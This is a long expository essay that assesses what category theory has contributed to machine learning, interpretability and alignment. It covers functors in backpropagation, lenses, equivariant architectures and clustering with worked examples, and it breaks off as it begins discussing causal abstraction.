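# Category theory in AI alignment and interpretability: what it has contributed

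## What category theory is, and what would count as a contribution

Category theory is the study of mathematical structures through the maps between them and how those maps compose. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded it in 1945, and it has since become a shared language for much of algebra, topology, logic and theoretical computer science. Researchers have also applied it to machine learning. Some use it for interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms why a trained model gives the outputs it gives, and some for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their builders and users intend.

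Engineers build neural networks by feeding the output of one layer into the next, and they choose the arrangement largely by what has worked before. Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson (2021), in *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers understand the individual components of complex models fairly well but their combinations poorly. Category theory is a mathematics of composition, so it ought to help here. Whether it has contributed more than a new vocabulary is disputed, and judging that requires some exact definitions and some agreement about what would count as success.

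### Categories, functors and natural transformations

A category consists of objects and arrows (also called morphisms), each of which runs from one object to another. If an arrow f ends at the object where an arrow g starts, the two have a composite, g∘f. Composition is associative, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. The arrows need not be functions. For example, the elements of any ordered set form a category with a single arrow from p to q whenever p ≤ q.

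The useful category for neural networks is the one Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) call **NN** in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. Its objects are the spaces ℝⁿ, whose points are lists of n real numbers, and its arrows are all the functions between them. A layer with n inputs and m outputs is an arrow from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, and the network is the composite of its layers. The activations, which are the numbers passed between layers, are points of these spaces.

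The example from here on is a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer, f, has two neurons, which compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Its second layer, g, adds them, so the composite g∘f computes the absolute difference of the two inputs. The inputs (5, 2) and (2, 5) produce different hidden activations, (3, 0) and (0, 3), but the same output, 3.

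A functor maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and arrows to arrows. It preserves identities and composition, so F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Theory* (1996) is the power set functor. Applied to a neural network, it sends each space to the collection of its subsets, and each layer f to the operation that turns a set A of inputs into f(A), the set of activations those inputs produce. Pushing a set of inputs through the layers one at a time gives the same result as pushing it through the whole network at once, so the functor preserves composition.

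Now suppose an engineer saves computation by replacing each set with the smallest rectangular box around it. The equation then fails. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so do h₁ and h₂, and the box around the hidden activations is the whole unit square. Adding its coordinates gives anything from 0 to 2, but the true output never exceeds 1. The engineer's bound is still safe because it contains every possible output, but it is wider than the true range, and the gap can grow over many layers.

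A natural transformation compares two functors, F and G, that have the same source and target categories. It gives each object X of the source category an arrow from F(X) to G(X). For every arrow from X to Y in the source category, going from F(X) to G(Y) through F(Y) must give the same result as going through G(X). The four arrows on these two routes form a square, which is said to commute when the results are the same.

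In the small network example, the source category is a bare diagram of three objects and two arrows, X → H → Y. One functor sends the diagram to the network, and another sends it to a simpler computation on single numbers, which takes an absolute value and then passes it on. Three arrows translate the network into the simpler computation: a turns the pair of inputs into the difference x₁ − x₂, b adds the two hidden activations, and c leaves the output unchanged.

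```
(x₁, x₂) ────f────▶ (h₁, h₂) ────g────▶  y
    │                   │                │
    a                   b                c
    ▼                   ▼                ▼
    d ───absolute──▶    s ───pass on──▶  y
           value
```

Starting from (5, 2), going across and then down gives (3, 0) and then 3, while going down and then across gives 3 and then 3. The two routes agree on every input in both squares, so a, b and c form a natural transformation from the network to its summary.

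A square commutes only if both routes give the same result on every input, so a single mismatch breaks it. Suppose training had left the second neuron with doubled weights, so that h₂ = max(0, 2(x₂ − x₁)). Nothing changes on (5, 2), but on (2, 5) the route through the network gives 6 and the route through the summary gives 3. Tests using only pairs with the larger number first would miss the fault. Commuting is also not enough to make a summary useful. If every space in the summary has just one point, every square commutes for any network, but the summary explains nothing. The summary above is useful because c keeps the output intact.

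Work in AI also uses adjunctions, which pair functors running in opposite directions, and sheaves, which record how pieces of local data fit together. Both are defined using the concepts above.

### String diagrams and compositional models

Real networks branch and merge, so a useful category of networks needs a way to run arrows in parallel as well as in sequence. Mathematicians call a category with such an operation, written ⊗, monoidal. Its arrows can be drawn as string diagrams, in which each object is a wire and each arrow is a box. Boxes on the same wire run one after the other, and boxes on neighbouring wires run in parallel. In the diagram of the small network's first layer, each input wire splits in two to feed two boxes, one per neuron, so each box receives both numbers.

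Engineers have long drawn similar pictures, called computational graphs. The category gives these drawings an exact meaning. For instance, sliding a box along its wire corresponds to the equation (f⊗g)∘(f′⊗g′) = (f∘f′)⊗(g∘g′), so redrawing a diagram by the permitted moves proves that two composites are equal.

The permitted moves vary with the category. If the boxes are functions, copying an output gives the same result as copying the input and running the function on each copy. This usually fails if the boxes are probability channels, which send each input to a probability distribution over outputs. For example, copying the result of one coin toss always gives two matching results, but two separate tosses may differ. The equation therefore distinguishes deterministic steps from random ones, and anyone who treats a sampling step as a function can draw false conclusions from the diagram.

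A diagram is only a plan for a model. To build the model, Tull and colleagues use what they call a compositional model. It starts from a signature, which lists the variables (wires), the generators (boxes), and any equations the boxes must satisfy. The signature generates a structure category, whose arrows are all the diagrams one can draw with those parts. A functor from the structure category to a semantics category, such as **NN**, then assigns a space to each wire and a function to each box. Because the structure category contains only what the signature generates, defining the functor on the wires and boxes determines it on every diagram.

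For the small network, the signature has the variables X, H and Y and the generators X → H and H → Y. The functor sends X and H to ℝ², Y to ℝ, and the generators to f and g. Training changes the functor but not the diagram, so two networks with the same architecture and different weights are two functors on the same structure category. With a different semantics category, the same diagram can describe a probabilistic model or a quantum circuit. Equations in the signature restrict which functors count as models. If we add a box that swaps the two inputs, and the equation that swapping them does not change the output, the original network is still a model. The version with the doubled weight is not, because it gives 3 on (5, 2) and 6 on (2, 5).

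None of this makes a network interpretable. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can be drawn as a string diagram, but the diagram's internal boxes have no human meaning attached. Tull and colleagues treat interpretation as something that somebody has to add to the diagram.

### From topology to machine learning

The subject began with an everyday word that mathematicians were using without a definition. Eilenberg and MacLane (1945), in *General Theory of Natural Equivalences*, open with a finite-dimensional vector space L and its dual T(L), the space of linear functions from L to the real numbers. The two have the same dimension, so they are isomorphic, but nobody can write down an isomorphism without first choosing a basis, and different bases give different isomorphisms. Between L and the dual of its dual there is one that needs no choice: send each vector x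 to the operation "evaluate at x". Mathematicians called the latter "natural". Eilenberg and MacLane turned the word into a test, namely that a square must commute for every linear map between spaces. The double dual passes, and they proved that no isomorphism from L to T(L) can. (The distinction has a modern cousin. Anyone who explains a network neuron by neuron has picked one basis for its activation space, and may need to say why that one.)

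The founders of category theory introduced categories only so that functors would have a domain and a codomain, and they described the concept as "essentially an auxiliary one". They also made modest claims for the theory. They thought it would supply exact hypotheses for certain limiting arguments and allow comparisons between branches of mathematics, and that it "may occasionally suggest new results by analogy".

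Over the following decade, topologists and algebraists began to study categories in their own right. In the 1960s, Joachim Lambek proposed treating formulas as objects and proofs as arrows, and William Lawvere developed the view that a model is a functor from syntax to semantics, a view that Tull and colleagues apply to AI. Category theory entered computer science through logic, since types and programs can stand in for formulas and proofs.

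Category theory was applied to machine learning later. In one early attempt, in 2000, Michael Healy modeled concept learning as a functor into a category of network architectures. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) traces current research to *Backprop as Functor*, published by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras in 2019. In 2021, Shiebler and colleagues divided the field into work on gradient-based learning, probability, and invariance and equivariance, which describe how a learner's output should change, if at all, when its input is transformed. *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (Jia, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers more recent work in these areas and adds topos theory, which studies categories rich enough to carry their own internal logic. Crescenzi set out to write a general survey but found the field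 too large, so he limited his to deep learning and expressly left out categorical work on explainable AI.

Enthusiasts describe category theory as a common standard. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) calls it a system of "interfaces" that a researcher learns once and then applies across many sciences. Surveys are more reserved. Shiebler and colleagues called its role in machine learning "still nascent", found the work on probability and the work on gradients largely disconnected, and noted that researchers had proved little about whether the generalised learning algorithms converge. Jia and colleagues, who admire the topos-based work, concede that its practical applicability is still debated. Papers continue to appear, including *Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (2025), which uses only categories, functors, natural transformations and products,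 and *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026), which aims to formalise and implement an algebra of deep learning.

### Five kinds of contribution

Papers in this area have similar titles but make very different claims, so it helps to sort the claims by what a reader gains from them.

Some papers restate a known fact in categorical terms. For example, the chain rule of calculus, which gives the derivative of a composite function, is one of seven axioms for a "Cartesian differential category", a category whose arrows have derivatives. A reversed form of the axiom describes backpropagation, which passes changes backwards through a network's layers to work out how to adjust its weights.

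A unification shows that several existing definitions are cases of one. The textbook example in mathematics is the product. Ordered pairs in set theory, direct products of groups and the word "and" in logic all satisfy a single definition, so a theorem about products holds for all of them. In machine learning, Jia and colleagues describe work that puts different optimisers (the rules by which training updates weights) in one framework, whereas an earlier author had listed them and compared their behaviour.

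A contribution can be a new theorem. For example, Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli proved that single linkage, a clustering procedure that keeps merging the two nearest groups of data points, is the only hierarchical procedure that is functorial and satisfies a few other conditions.

A working method is something an engineer can run, such as the graph networks that Pim de Haan and colleagues designed in 2020. Every layer in these networks is a natural transformation, meaning that relabelling the nodes and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then relabelling. Earlier networks of this type had to apply the same operation to every graph, but naturality permits different operations on different graphs, provided that they still commute with relabelling.

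The last kind of contribution is a finding about a trained model. Suppose engineers train a network to compare quantities without constraining its hidden layer. A researcher then discovers that two of the layer's neurons hold the one-sided differences h₁ and h₂, and measures how nearly the squares drawn earlier commute on fresh inputs. That would count as a finding because the researcher could have found something else.

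Restatement is the weakest of the five, as the category **NN** shows. **NN** contains every function between its spaces, so a network with random weights is an arrow in it, as is the same network after training, and again after half of its trained weights are scrambled. A description that fits all three equally well doesn't identify what training produced. Restatements are usually defended on the grounds that they lead to useful results later, and some do. For example, once derivatives are defined by axioms, the same account of learning applies in settings without ordinary calculus, such as polynomial circuits. In such cases, the credit belongs to the resulting method or theorem.

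Interpretability studies particular trained networks, so findings about those networks are the most directly relevant to it. People disagree about whether category theory was ever essential to reaching such a finding, which is a separate question.

Still, a theorem can be useful without an empirical finding. Since single linkage is the only method that meets Carlsson and Mémoli's conditions, anyone whose data it handles badly has to give up one of those conditions. A method can also build in a property that researchers would otherwise have to establish by inspection. How de Haan's trained networks respond to a relabelling of the nodes is known from their design, though what else they have learned remains as obscure as ever. Such guarantees don't depend on categorical vocabulary. Shiebler and colleagues observe that many researchers on equivariance derive these properties directly, without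 defining a category.

### What alignment and interpretability need from a formal language

Both fields need definitions precise enough that two people examining the same system would agree on whether it satisfies them. They often fall far short of this. Tull and colleagues describe the literature on explainable AI as large, piecemeal and short of agreed foundations, and note that nobody in it defines "intrinsically interpretable" precisely, though everybody cites the same examples. Alignment has the same problem with words such as "agent" and "goal". A formal definition can at least be tested against counterexamples, but it can be perfectly checkable and still capture a different property from the one its writers meant, and category theory can't reveal that mismatch.

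Alignment particularly needs guarantees that hold under composition. Developers connect models to tools, other programs and each other, and proving a safety property for each part is of limited use if the property no longer holds when the parts are combined. The functor equation describes the ideal case, in which the result for the whole follows exactly from the results for the parts. The engineer's boxes illustrate a weaker case that is often good enough, in which the bound for the whole still holds but is too cautious. A formal language should make clear which of these cases applies, if either does.

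Interpretability urgently needs ways to compare explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin notes that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, can look essentially the same for different answers, so the same map could explain why a picture might show a Siberian husky or why it might show a flute. An explanation that names intermediate steps offers more to test. Suppose a rival account of the small network says that it finds the larger and the smaller of its two inputs and then subtracts. This account predicts the right output every time, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can separate it from the summary given earlier, but examining the hidden layer can. The hidden activations are (3, 0) for both (5, 2) and (4, 1), while the larger input is 5 in one case and 4 in the other. These two inputs are enough to show that no function of the hidden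 activations can recover the larger input. The left-hand square therefore cannot be completed for the rival account if the inputs keep their ordinary meaning.

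## Functors in machine learning: training, architectures and clustering

Most uses of functors in machine learning concern how people choose to train a network, arrange its layers, or group data. The functor equation restricts these choices, and its usefulness depends largely on how much it rules out.

### Training a network part by part

Training adjusts a network's weights so that its outputs move closer to the correct answers, usually by gradient descent. A loss function measures the error on an example, and backpropagation computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

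*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) shows how to join two learning algorithms into one. Suppose one algorithm learns a function from A to B and another learns a function from B to C, while the training data pair inputs in A with correct answers in C. The second algorithm can use the first one's output as its input and the correct answer as its target. The first algorithm has an input but no target, because the data don't include the correct value in B. To supply this target, each algorithm sends a value, called a request, back to the one before it.

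A learner from A to B, in their definition, has four parts:

- a set P of possible parameters
- an implementation function I, which takes a parameter and an input to an output
- an update function U, which takes a parameter, an input and a target to a new parameter
- a request function r, which takes the same three things to a value in A

When a composite of two learners is trained on an input a and an answer c, the first learner computes an output b from a. The second learner uses (b, c) as its training example, updates its parameters and computes a request b′. The first learner then updates its parameters on (a, b′), treating b′ as the correct answer. This composition is associative if we ignore differences in how learners label their parameters, so learners are the arrows of a category called **Learn**. The arrows of another category, **Para**, are differentiable functions with parameters,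 such as a neural network without a specified training method.

For a fixed step size and error function, the main theorem gives a functor from **Para** to **Learn**. This means that joining two layers and then applying gradient descent produces the same learner as applying gradient descent to each layer and then joining the two learners.

A network with two layers and one weight per layer is enough to check this. Let y = wx and z = vy, with w = 2 and v = 3. The input x = 1 gives y = 2 and z = 6. If the correct answer is 5 and the loss is ½(z − 5)², the loss is 0.5. If we treat the network as the single function z = vwx, the gradient of the loss is (z − 5)·vx = 3 for w and (z − 5)·wx = 2 for v.

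Calculating the gradients one layer at a time gives the same values as calculating them for the whole network. The second layer has input 2, output 6 and target 5, so the gradient for v is (6 − 5)·2 = 2. With squared error, the request is the layer's input minus the gradient with respect to that input, or 2 − (6 − 5)·3 = −1. The first layer uses this request as its target. Its output was 2, so the gradient for w is (2 − (−1))·1 = 3. With a step size of 0.1, w falls to 1.7 and v to 2.8, and the network's output becomes 4.76.

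The request of −1 is in the right direction from 2 but overshoots. Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error, but an input of −1 would make the second layer output −3, which is much further from 5 than 6 is. A small move from 2 towards −1 does reduce the error, and gradient descent takes only small steps.

The theorem also requires that, for each prediction and gradient, exactly one target makes the error function produce that gradient. Otherwise, a layer cannot convert its gradient into a request. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error does not because its slope takes only two values.

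How much does this add to the chain rule? Fong and colleagues sketch the proof as an observation that the chain rule is functorial, and they concede that training each part on its own data is to some extent well known. Their theorem does give an explicit condition on the error function. It also covers any differentiable block, however an engineer cuts up the network, so nothing depends on the usual alternation of linear maps and activation functions. Still, a programmer who already trusted backpropagation would not compute anything differently after reading the paper. It is mainly a restatement, although a productive one: it identified the two-way structure that later work built on. (*GAIA* (2024), a proposed foundation for generative AI, reuses the functor directly.)

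### Lenses and the rest of the training loop

In *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues pass gradients backwards instead of requests, so they don't need the condition on the error function. They build everything from lenses, which are pairs of functions running in opposite directions. The forward function takes an input to an output. The backward function takes the same input and a change to the output, and returns a change to the input. Composed lenses run their forward functions in order and then their backward functions in reverse order, and each backward function reuses the input that its layer received on the way forward. A parametric lens also has parameters, and its backward function returns a change to them along with the change to the input.

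In the two-layer example, the loss sends a gradient of 1 back to z. The second layer's backward function multiplies this by y to get 2 for v, and by v to get 3 for y. The first layer then multiplies that 3 by x to get 3 for w, and by w to get 6 for x, so no step produces the odd target of −1.

In ordinary training, engineers discard the 6, which is the gradient for the network's own input. In deep dreaming, they keep it and discard the other two. They hold the weights fixed and repeatedly adjust an image, for example to raise a classifier's cat score. Cruttwell and colleagues make the difference precise by placing the update rule on the parameter wire for ordinary training and on the input wire for deep dreaming.

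They treat the loss function and the learning rate as parametric lenses too. The optimiser becomes a lens attached to the parameter wire. Its backward function computes the new weights, and its forward function chooses the weights at which the network runs. Several widely used optimisers fit this form:

| Optimiser | What it stores between steps | Weights at which the network runs |
|---|---|---|
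| Basic gradient descent | Nothing | Current weights |
| Momentum | The previous update | Current weights |
| Nesterov momentum | The previous update | Current weights, shifted using the previous update |
| Adagrad | Accumulated squared gradients | Current weights |
| Adam | Running averages of the gradients and of their squares | Current weights |

I would normally suspect a framework that fits everything, but this one does locate a difference.

 

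Momentum and Nesterov momentum store the same thing but differ in the forward function, which programmers usually handle as a special case. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024), which continues this work, similarly describes the lens account's advance over Fong and colleagues, who had combined the loss and the optimiser into one functor. The lens account makes each a separate part that an engineer can swap.

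Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a small Python library in which a model is a composite of lenses. They trained the same model on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, in their library and in Keras, a mainstream framework, and got comparable accuracy. This is expected if both programs compute the same gradients, so the experiment checks the code but doesn't show any improvement in learning.

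### Training circuits that have no slopes

The clearest gain over the chain rule comes in settings where ordinary calculus doesn't apply. In *Reverse Derivative Ascent*, Wilson and Zanasi (2021) trained Boolean circuits, which compute with zeros and ones. Engineers usually get a fast binary circuit by training a network with real-valued weights and then extracting a circuit from it. Wilson and Zanasi instead adjusted the circuit's own bits. They used the reverse derivative that the axioms supply for polynomials over the two-element number system, where addition is XOR and multiplication is AND.

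Their smallest example is a lookup table with two parameter bits, θ₀ and θ₁, which returns θ₀ when the input bit x is 0 and θ₁ when it is 1. The table can be written as the polynomial θ₀ + (θ₀ + θ₁)x. Its derivative is 1 + x with respect to θ₀ and x with respect to θ₁. If the circuit gives the wrong answer at x = 1, the derivatives are 0 and 1, so the rule correctly flips θ₁ and leaves θ₀ alone.

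Two Boolean circuits that compute the same function can have different derivatives. For bits, x AND x equals x, so a circuit that copies a bit and ANDs the copies computes the same function as a bare wire. But the derivative of x² is 2x, which is 0 in this number system, while the derivative of x is 1. Wilson and Zanasi avoid the problem by differentiating only "safe" circuits, in which no input reaches both sides of an AND gate, and they prove that every circuit has a safe equivalent. However, joining two safe circuits can produce an unsafe one, so the resulting derivative for Boolean circuits does not obey the chain rule, and the functor equation that holds for the polynomials fails for the circuits.

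Wilson and Zanasi's experiments were modest. On the Iris data, which record four measurements for each of 150 flowers, they rounded every measurement to a single bit and trained a 16-entry lookup table. It reached 98.0% accuracy on two of the species and 73.3% on all three. On MNIST they separated zeros from ones with 99.2% accuracy. They cite 99.13% for BinaryConnect, an earlier method for networks with binary weights, but warn that this figure is for all ten digits, a much harder problem. The MNIST run used a brute-force derivative, computed by flipping bits one at a time, instead of the compositional one. The categorical axioms therefore led to a working method, but these results are not evidence that it competes with ordinary training.

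Compilers are the other practical product. In *The simple essence of automatic differentiation* (2018), Conal Elliott required differentiation to be a functor, derived an algorithm from that requirement, and implemented it as a compiler plugin. He left a detailed performance comparison with conventional methods to future work. *CATGRAD* (Wilson, 2024) presented an open-source compiler that takes a model as a string diagram, maps it functorially to a single training step, and emits code that runs without a deep learning framework. Usually, a framework such as PyTorch computes the derivatives.

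Functoriality lets a compiler writer supply derivatives only for the primitive operations, because composition then determines the derivatives of programs built from them. This does not guarantee a correct result. As *Freely Generated Categorical Structures and Automatic Differentiation* (2026) explains, the primitive derivatives must be right, and someone must still prove that the transformed program computes the derivative of the original. *Functorial String Diagrams for Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2021) notes that the axioms of reverse derivative categories do not naturally accommodate higher-order functions, which take other functions as inputs and are common in real programs.

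### Architectures as maps between algebras

*An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) observed that categorical work on neural networks had so far mainly produced abstract accounts of gradient-based learning. *Position* (2024), which launched "categorical deep learning", addressed network design. Designers sometimes state constraints on a network, such as that shifting an image should shift the output, and sometimes write out the operations it performs. *Position* proposes a single theory for both, built on monads. Two of its lead authors worked at Symbolica, a company that adopted the approach.

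A monad is a functor M from a category to itself, together with two natural transformations. The unit maps each X into M(X), and the multiplication flattens M(M(X)) into M(X). Flattening three levels into one must give the same result whichever two are flattened first, and adding a level with the unit and then flattening must change nothing.

For symmetries, M(X) is the set of pairs (g, x), where x is a piece of data and g is a transformation from some group, such as the shifts of an image. Each pair represents applying g to x, without computing the result. The unit pairs x with the transformation that does nothing, and the multiplication combines applying h and then g into a single transformation.

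An algebra for the monad is a set A with a function from M(A) to A that carries out the instructions, consistently with the unit and the multiplication. A map between two algebras is a function f that makes a square commute, meaning that transforming the data and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming. The equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) expresses this property, called equivariance, which designers of symmetry-respecting networks want each layer to have.

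The smallest useful case is a linear layer on two numbers that must commute with swapping them. If the swap comes first, the layer with rows (a, b) and (c, d) gives (a·x₂ + b·x₁, c·x₂ + d·x₁). If the swap comes last, the result is (c·x₁ + d·x₂, a·x₁ + b·x₂). These agree on every input only if a = d and b = c:

```
( a  b )              ( a  b )
( c  d )   becomes    ( b  a )
```

If swapping a layer's two inputs must swap its two hidden activations, its weight matrix must have rows (a, b) and (b, a), which reduces four free parameters to two. The first layer of the absolute-difference network from the previous section has this form, with a = 1 and b = −1. The version with the doubled weight has rows (1, −1) and (−2, 2), which do not fit this form. On a ring of 100 pixels, requiring a layer to commute with shifts reduces the number of independent weights from 10,000 to 100. The resulting layer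 is a convolution, the standard building block of image networks.

This result does not require monads. Researchers in geometric deep learning, which derives layers from symmetries, had been solving such equations for years, and *Position* presents the result as a recovery of their work. The argument for using monads therefore depends on what else they cover.

Groups contain only reversible transformations, and many operations in computing are not reversible. Adding an item to the front of a list produces a different list, and an algorithm that finds a shortest path throws information away. To handle lists, *Position* drops the monad's extra structure and uses a functor F, which sends X to a set containing one special element and all pairs of an item and an element of X. An algebra for F needs only a starting value and a rule for combining an item with an existing result. A map from lists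 to such an algebra must then satisfy two equations:

- the empty list goes to the starting value
- a list with first item h and remainder t goes to the combination of h with the result for t

A starting value and a combining rule determine exactly one function on lists. If the starting value is 0 and the rule is addition, the function sends the list (3, 4) to 3 + (4 + 0) = 7. If the rule is a small network with weights, the same construction describes a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. Another functor, for binary trees, uses one rule for leaves and another for joining two branches, and gives recursive neural networks. With the arrows of the algebra reversed, the construction describes machines that keep taking inputs and producing outputs.

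*Position* also explains how a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. It uses a version of **Para** that also has arrows between arrows, which record changes of parameters. One such change copies a single weight into two slots, which is how engineers tie weights. The paper proves that a relaxed kind of algebra in this setting always comes with coherent ways to copy and discard its parameters, so weight sharing follows from the definition. The paper also conjectures a more general statement linking single network cells to the full networks they generate.

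This is a serious unification, and the weight-sharing result is a theorem. But recurrent networks and convolutions existed decades before the theory, and the paper reports no experiment in which the theory led to a better network. Much more ambitiously, the paper closes by suggesting that designers may eventually specify the kinds of argument a network can use, and that this is the right path to "verifiable AI". The list example is far from that, because its equations fix the order in which a recurrent network reads its input but don't restrict what the network's internal state comes to represent.

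Later papers have extended the theory. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) treats equivariance as naturality and proves a universal approximation theorem covering groups, ordered sets, graphs and cellular sheaves. Such a theorem guarantees that networks of a given type can approximate any continuous function with the required symmetry as closely as desired. *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning* (2026) proves another using coalgebras, which are algebras with their arrows reversed. Both theorems concern what networks can represent, not what training will find. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) criticises categorical deep learning as "typically descriptive" and offers a procedure for deriving architectures from logical specifications.

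### Designs that people built and tested

Naturality changed what de Haan and colleagues could build when they designed natural graph networks. The categorical definition showed that the earlier, stricter condition on the layers was unnecessary, although one could write their new condition without mentioning natural transformations. In the local version of these networks, the weights on an edge can depend on the shape of the surrounding graph, and only edges whose surroundings have the same shape share weights. De Haan's team implemented one practical version and reported good performance on several benchmarks.

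In 2022, Andrew Dudzik and Petar Veličković used category theory to connect graph networks with dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. The standard example is finding shortest paths. Suppose two towns lie 3 and 4 miles from the start, and roads of 5 and 1 miles lead from them to a third town. The algorithm adds each road to the distance already covered, getting 8 and 5, and keeps the minimum, 5. A graph network similarly copies values from nodes to edges, combines them with edge data, and aggregates the results at the receiving nodes. Dudzik and Veličković described both with the same diagram, in which "add, then take the minimum" replaces "multiply, then add". Other researchers had already noticed the resemblance for particular algorithms. The categorical account made it general, and Dudzik and Veličković used it to design networks for tasks about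 edges, which they tested on CLRS, a benchmark of classical algorithms.

*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) tests functoriality more directly. It compiles network designs from formal specifications, so that the output for two joined pieces of input is the two outputs joined. The paper compares such a decoder with one that uses attention, which lets each position in a transformer draw on others. The task is to generate loops from words (sequences of symbols). The attention decoder has 3.4 times as many parameters and obeys several of the same constraints, but its performance still degrades on longer words. The paper attributes this to attention across segments, which breaks the functor equation.

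This is useful evidence because the larger model did worse. But functoriality is a good constraint for tasks like this one, where the right answer for the whole is the right answers for the parts joined together. It is a bad constraint for problems without that structure. Human language often lacks it, since a later clause can change what an earlier one means, and a network that processed each clause separately would miss the change.

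Diagrams have also found a use in making attention faster. Attention compares every position in a text with every other, and much of the cost comes from moving the resulting table of scores in and out of slow memory. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing the whole table. It works through the data in blocks and keeps running totals. Suppose attention must average the values 6, 3 and 8 with weights 1, 2 and 1. After the first value, the program stores a weighted sum of 6 and a total weight of 1. After the second it stores 12 and 3, and after the third 20 and 4, so the average is 5. It never needs all three values at once. (Real implementations also store the largest score so far, to keep the numbers from overflowing.)

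In *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024), Vincent Abbott and Gioele Zardini derived this kind of algorithm from string diagrams. The wires represent the dimensions of the data, and relabelling a wire shows which dimensions a graphics processor can split into blocks or stream through fast memory. The diagram can also be used to estimate how much data has to move. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* pursues the same broad idea, that one compositional description of a model can serve as a mathematical function, a graph to manipulate, or instructions for a machine.

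Abbott and Zardini put the speed-up from FlashAttention at about six times over ordinary PyTorch, but the credit for it goes to engineers who found the method by hand. The stronger argument for diagrams is their point that FlashAttention took three versions over three years to develop, since a systematic derivation might take much less time. The convincing test would be to derive a new kernel, the low-level program that runs on the processor, from a diagram and show that it outperforms the best hand-written version on the same hardware.

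### Clustering and the uniqueness of single linkage

Clustering algorithms sort data points into groups using the distances between them. In 2002, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no algorithm producing a single grouping can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: every possible grouping of the points arises from some set of distances.
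- Consistency: the groups stay the same if points within a group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart.

The proof is by contradiction. By richness, one set of distances puts all the points in one group, and another leaves every point on its own. We can shrink the second set by a common factor until each distance is smaller than its counterpart in the first. By scale invariance, every point is still on its own. But we can also get the shrunken distances from the first set by moving the members of the single group closer together, so by consistency all the points must still be in one group. With two or more points, these results contradict each other.

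Unlike Kleinberg, Carlsson and Mémoli used category theory, and they reached a positive result by changing the output and the conditions. Their algorithms produce a hierarchy, which gives each pair of points a height at which the two join the same group. In single linkage, that height is the smallest distance t for which one can get from one point to the other through the data in steps no longer than t.

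Carlsson and Mémoli make finite sets of points into a category whose arrows are the maps that never increase the distance between two points. A clustering method is functorial if these maps also never increase the height at which two points merge. Adding a point to a data set gives an arrow from the old set to the new one, so under a functorial method, the new point never raises the height at which two existing points merge.

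Complete linkage, a popular alternative that measures the distance between two groups by the two members that are furthest apart, fails this test. Two points at 0 and 2 on a line merge at height 2. If we add a point at 3, the points at 2 and 3 merge first, at height 1, and the point at 0 joins them at height 3, its distance from the furthest member. The new point raises the merging height of the original pair from 2 to 3, whereas under single linkage it stays at 2.

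Functoriality and one further condition, that two points on their own merge at exactly the distance between them, are enough to determine the method. (Carlsson and Mémoli's original list also said that no points may merge below the smallest distance in the data, but this follows from the other conditions.) Take two points whose single-linkage height is t:

1. A chain of hops no longer than t connects them. Each hop is an arrow from a two-point set into the data, so its ends merge at height t or lower. Since groups only grow as the height rises, the ends of the whole chain also merge at height t or lower.
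2. No chain of hops shorter than t connects them. Send every point within reach of the first by such hops to one end of a two-point set with distance t, and send all other points to the other end. Points sent to different ends were at least t apart, so this map is an arrow. The two ends merge at height t, so the original points cannot merge any lower.

The height must therefore be exactly t, as in single linkage. The theorem does more than redescribe clustering, because its conditions rule out other well-defined methods, such as complete linkage. The conditions are stated without reference to chains or hops, yet only single linkage satisfies them.

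Functoriality in this form may not be desirable, because single linkage has a well-known defect. A thin trail of stray points between two obvious groups is enough to join them. One way to avoid this is to weaken functoriality by allowing fewer arrows. If a map may not send two points to the same place, step 2 of the argument no longer works, and Carlsson and Mémoli showed that other methods then qualify, including some that take account of the density of the points. The inequalities don't require categorical language, but studying the effect of varying the arrows is characteristically categorical, and it was useful here.

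All these results constrain a procedure or a design, but they don't determine what a trained network has learned. In the two-layer example, w = 1 with v = 5 fits the data perfectly, and so does w = −1 with v = −5. The same functor describes the training of both networks, although their hidden values have opposite signs. Likewise, a layer with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) computes differences, while one with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) computes sums. Both layers commute with the swap, so someone who knows only that the architecture is equivariant can't tell which one training produced.

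## Natural transformations and causal explanations of neural networks

To learn which computation training produced, someone has to look inside the network, but what they find can mislead them. For example, a hidden neuron may track a meaningful quantity that the later layers ignore. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the internal steps behind a model's behaviour, therefore overwrite an internal value and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Causal abstraction formalises this test, and its main condition is a commuting square.

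### Interchange interventions

The explanation under test is a small causal model. It has a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from its direct causes, and no loops. To intervene on a variable, we ignore its rule, set it to a value we choose and run the other rules as usual. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published the standard definitions of abstraction between such models in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues began applying the idea to neural networks in 2021.

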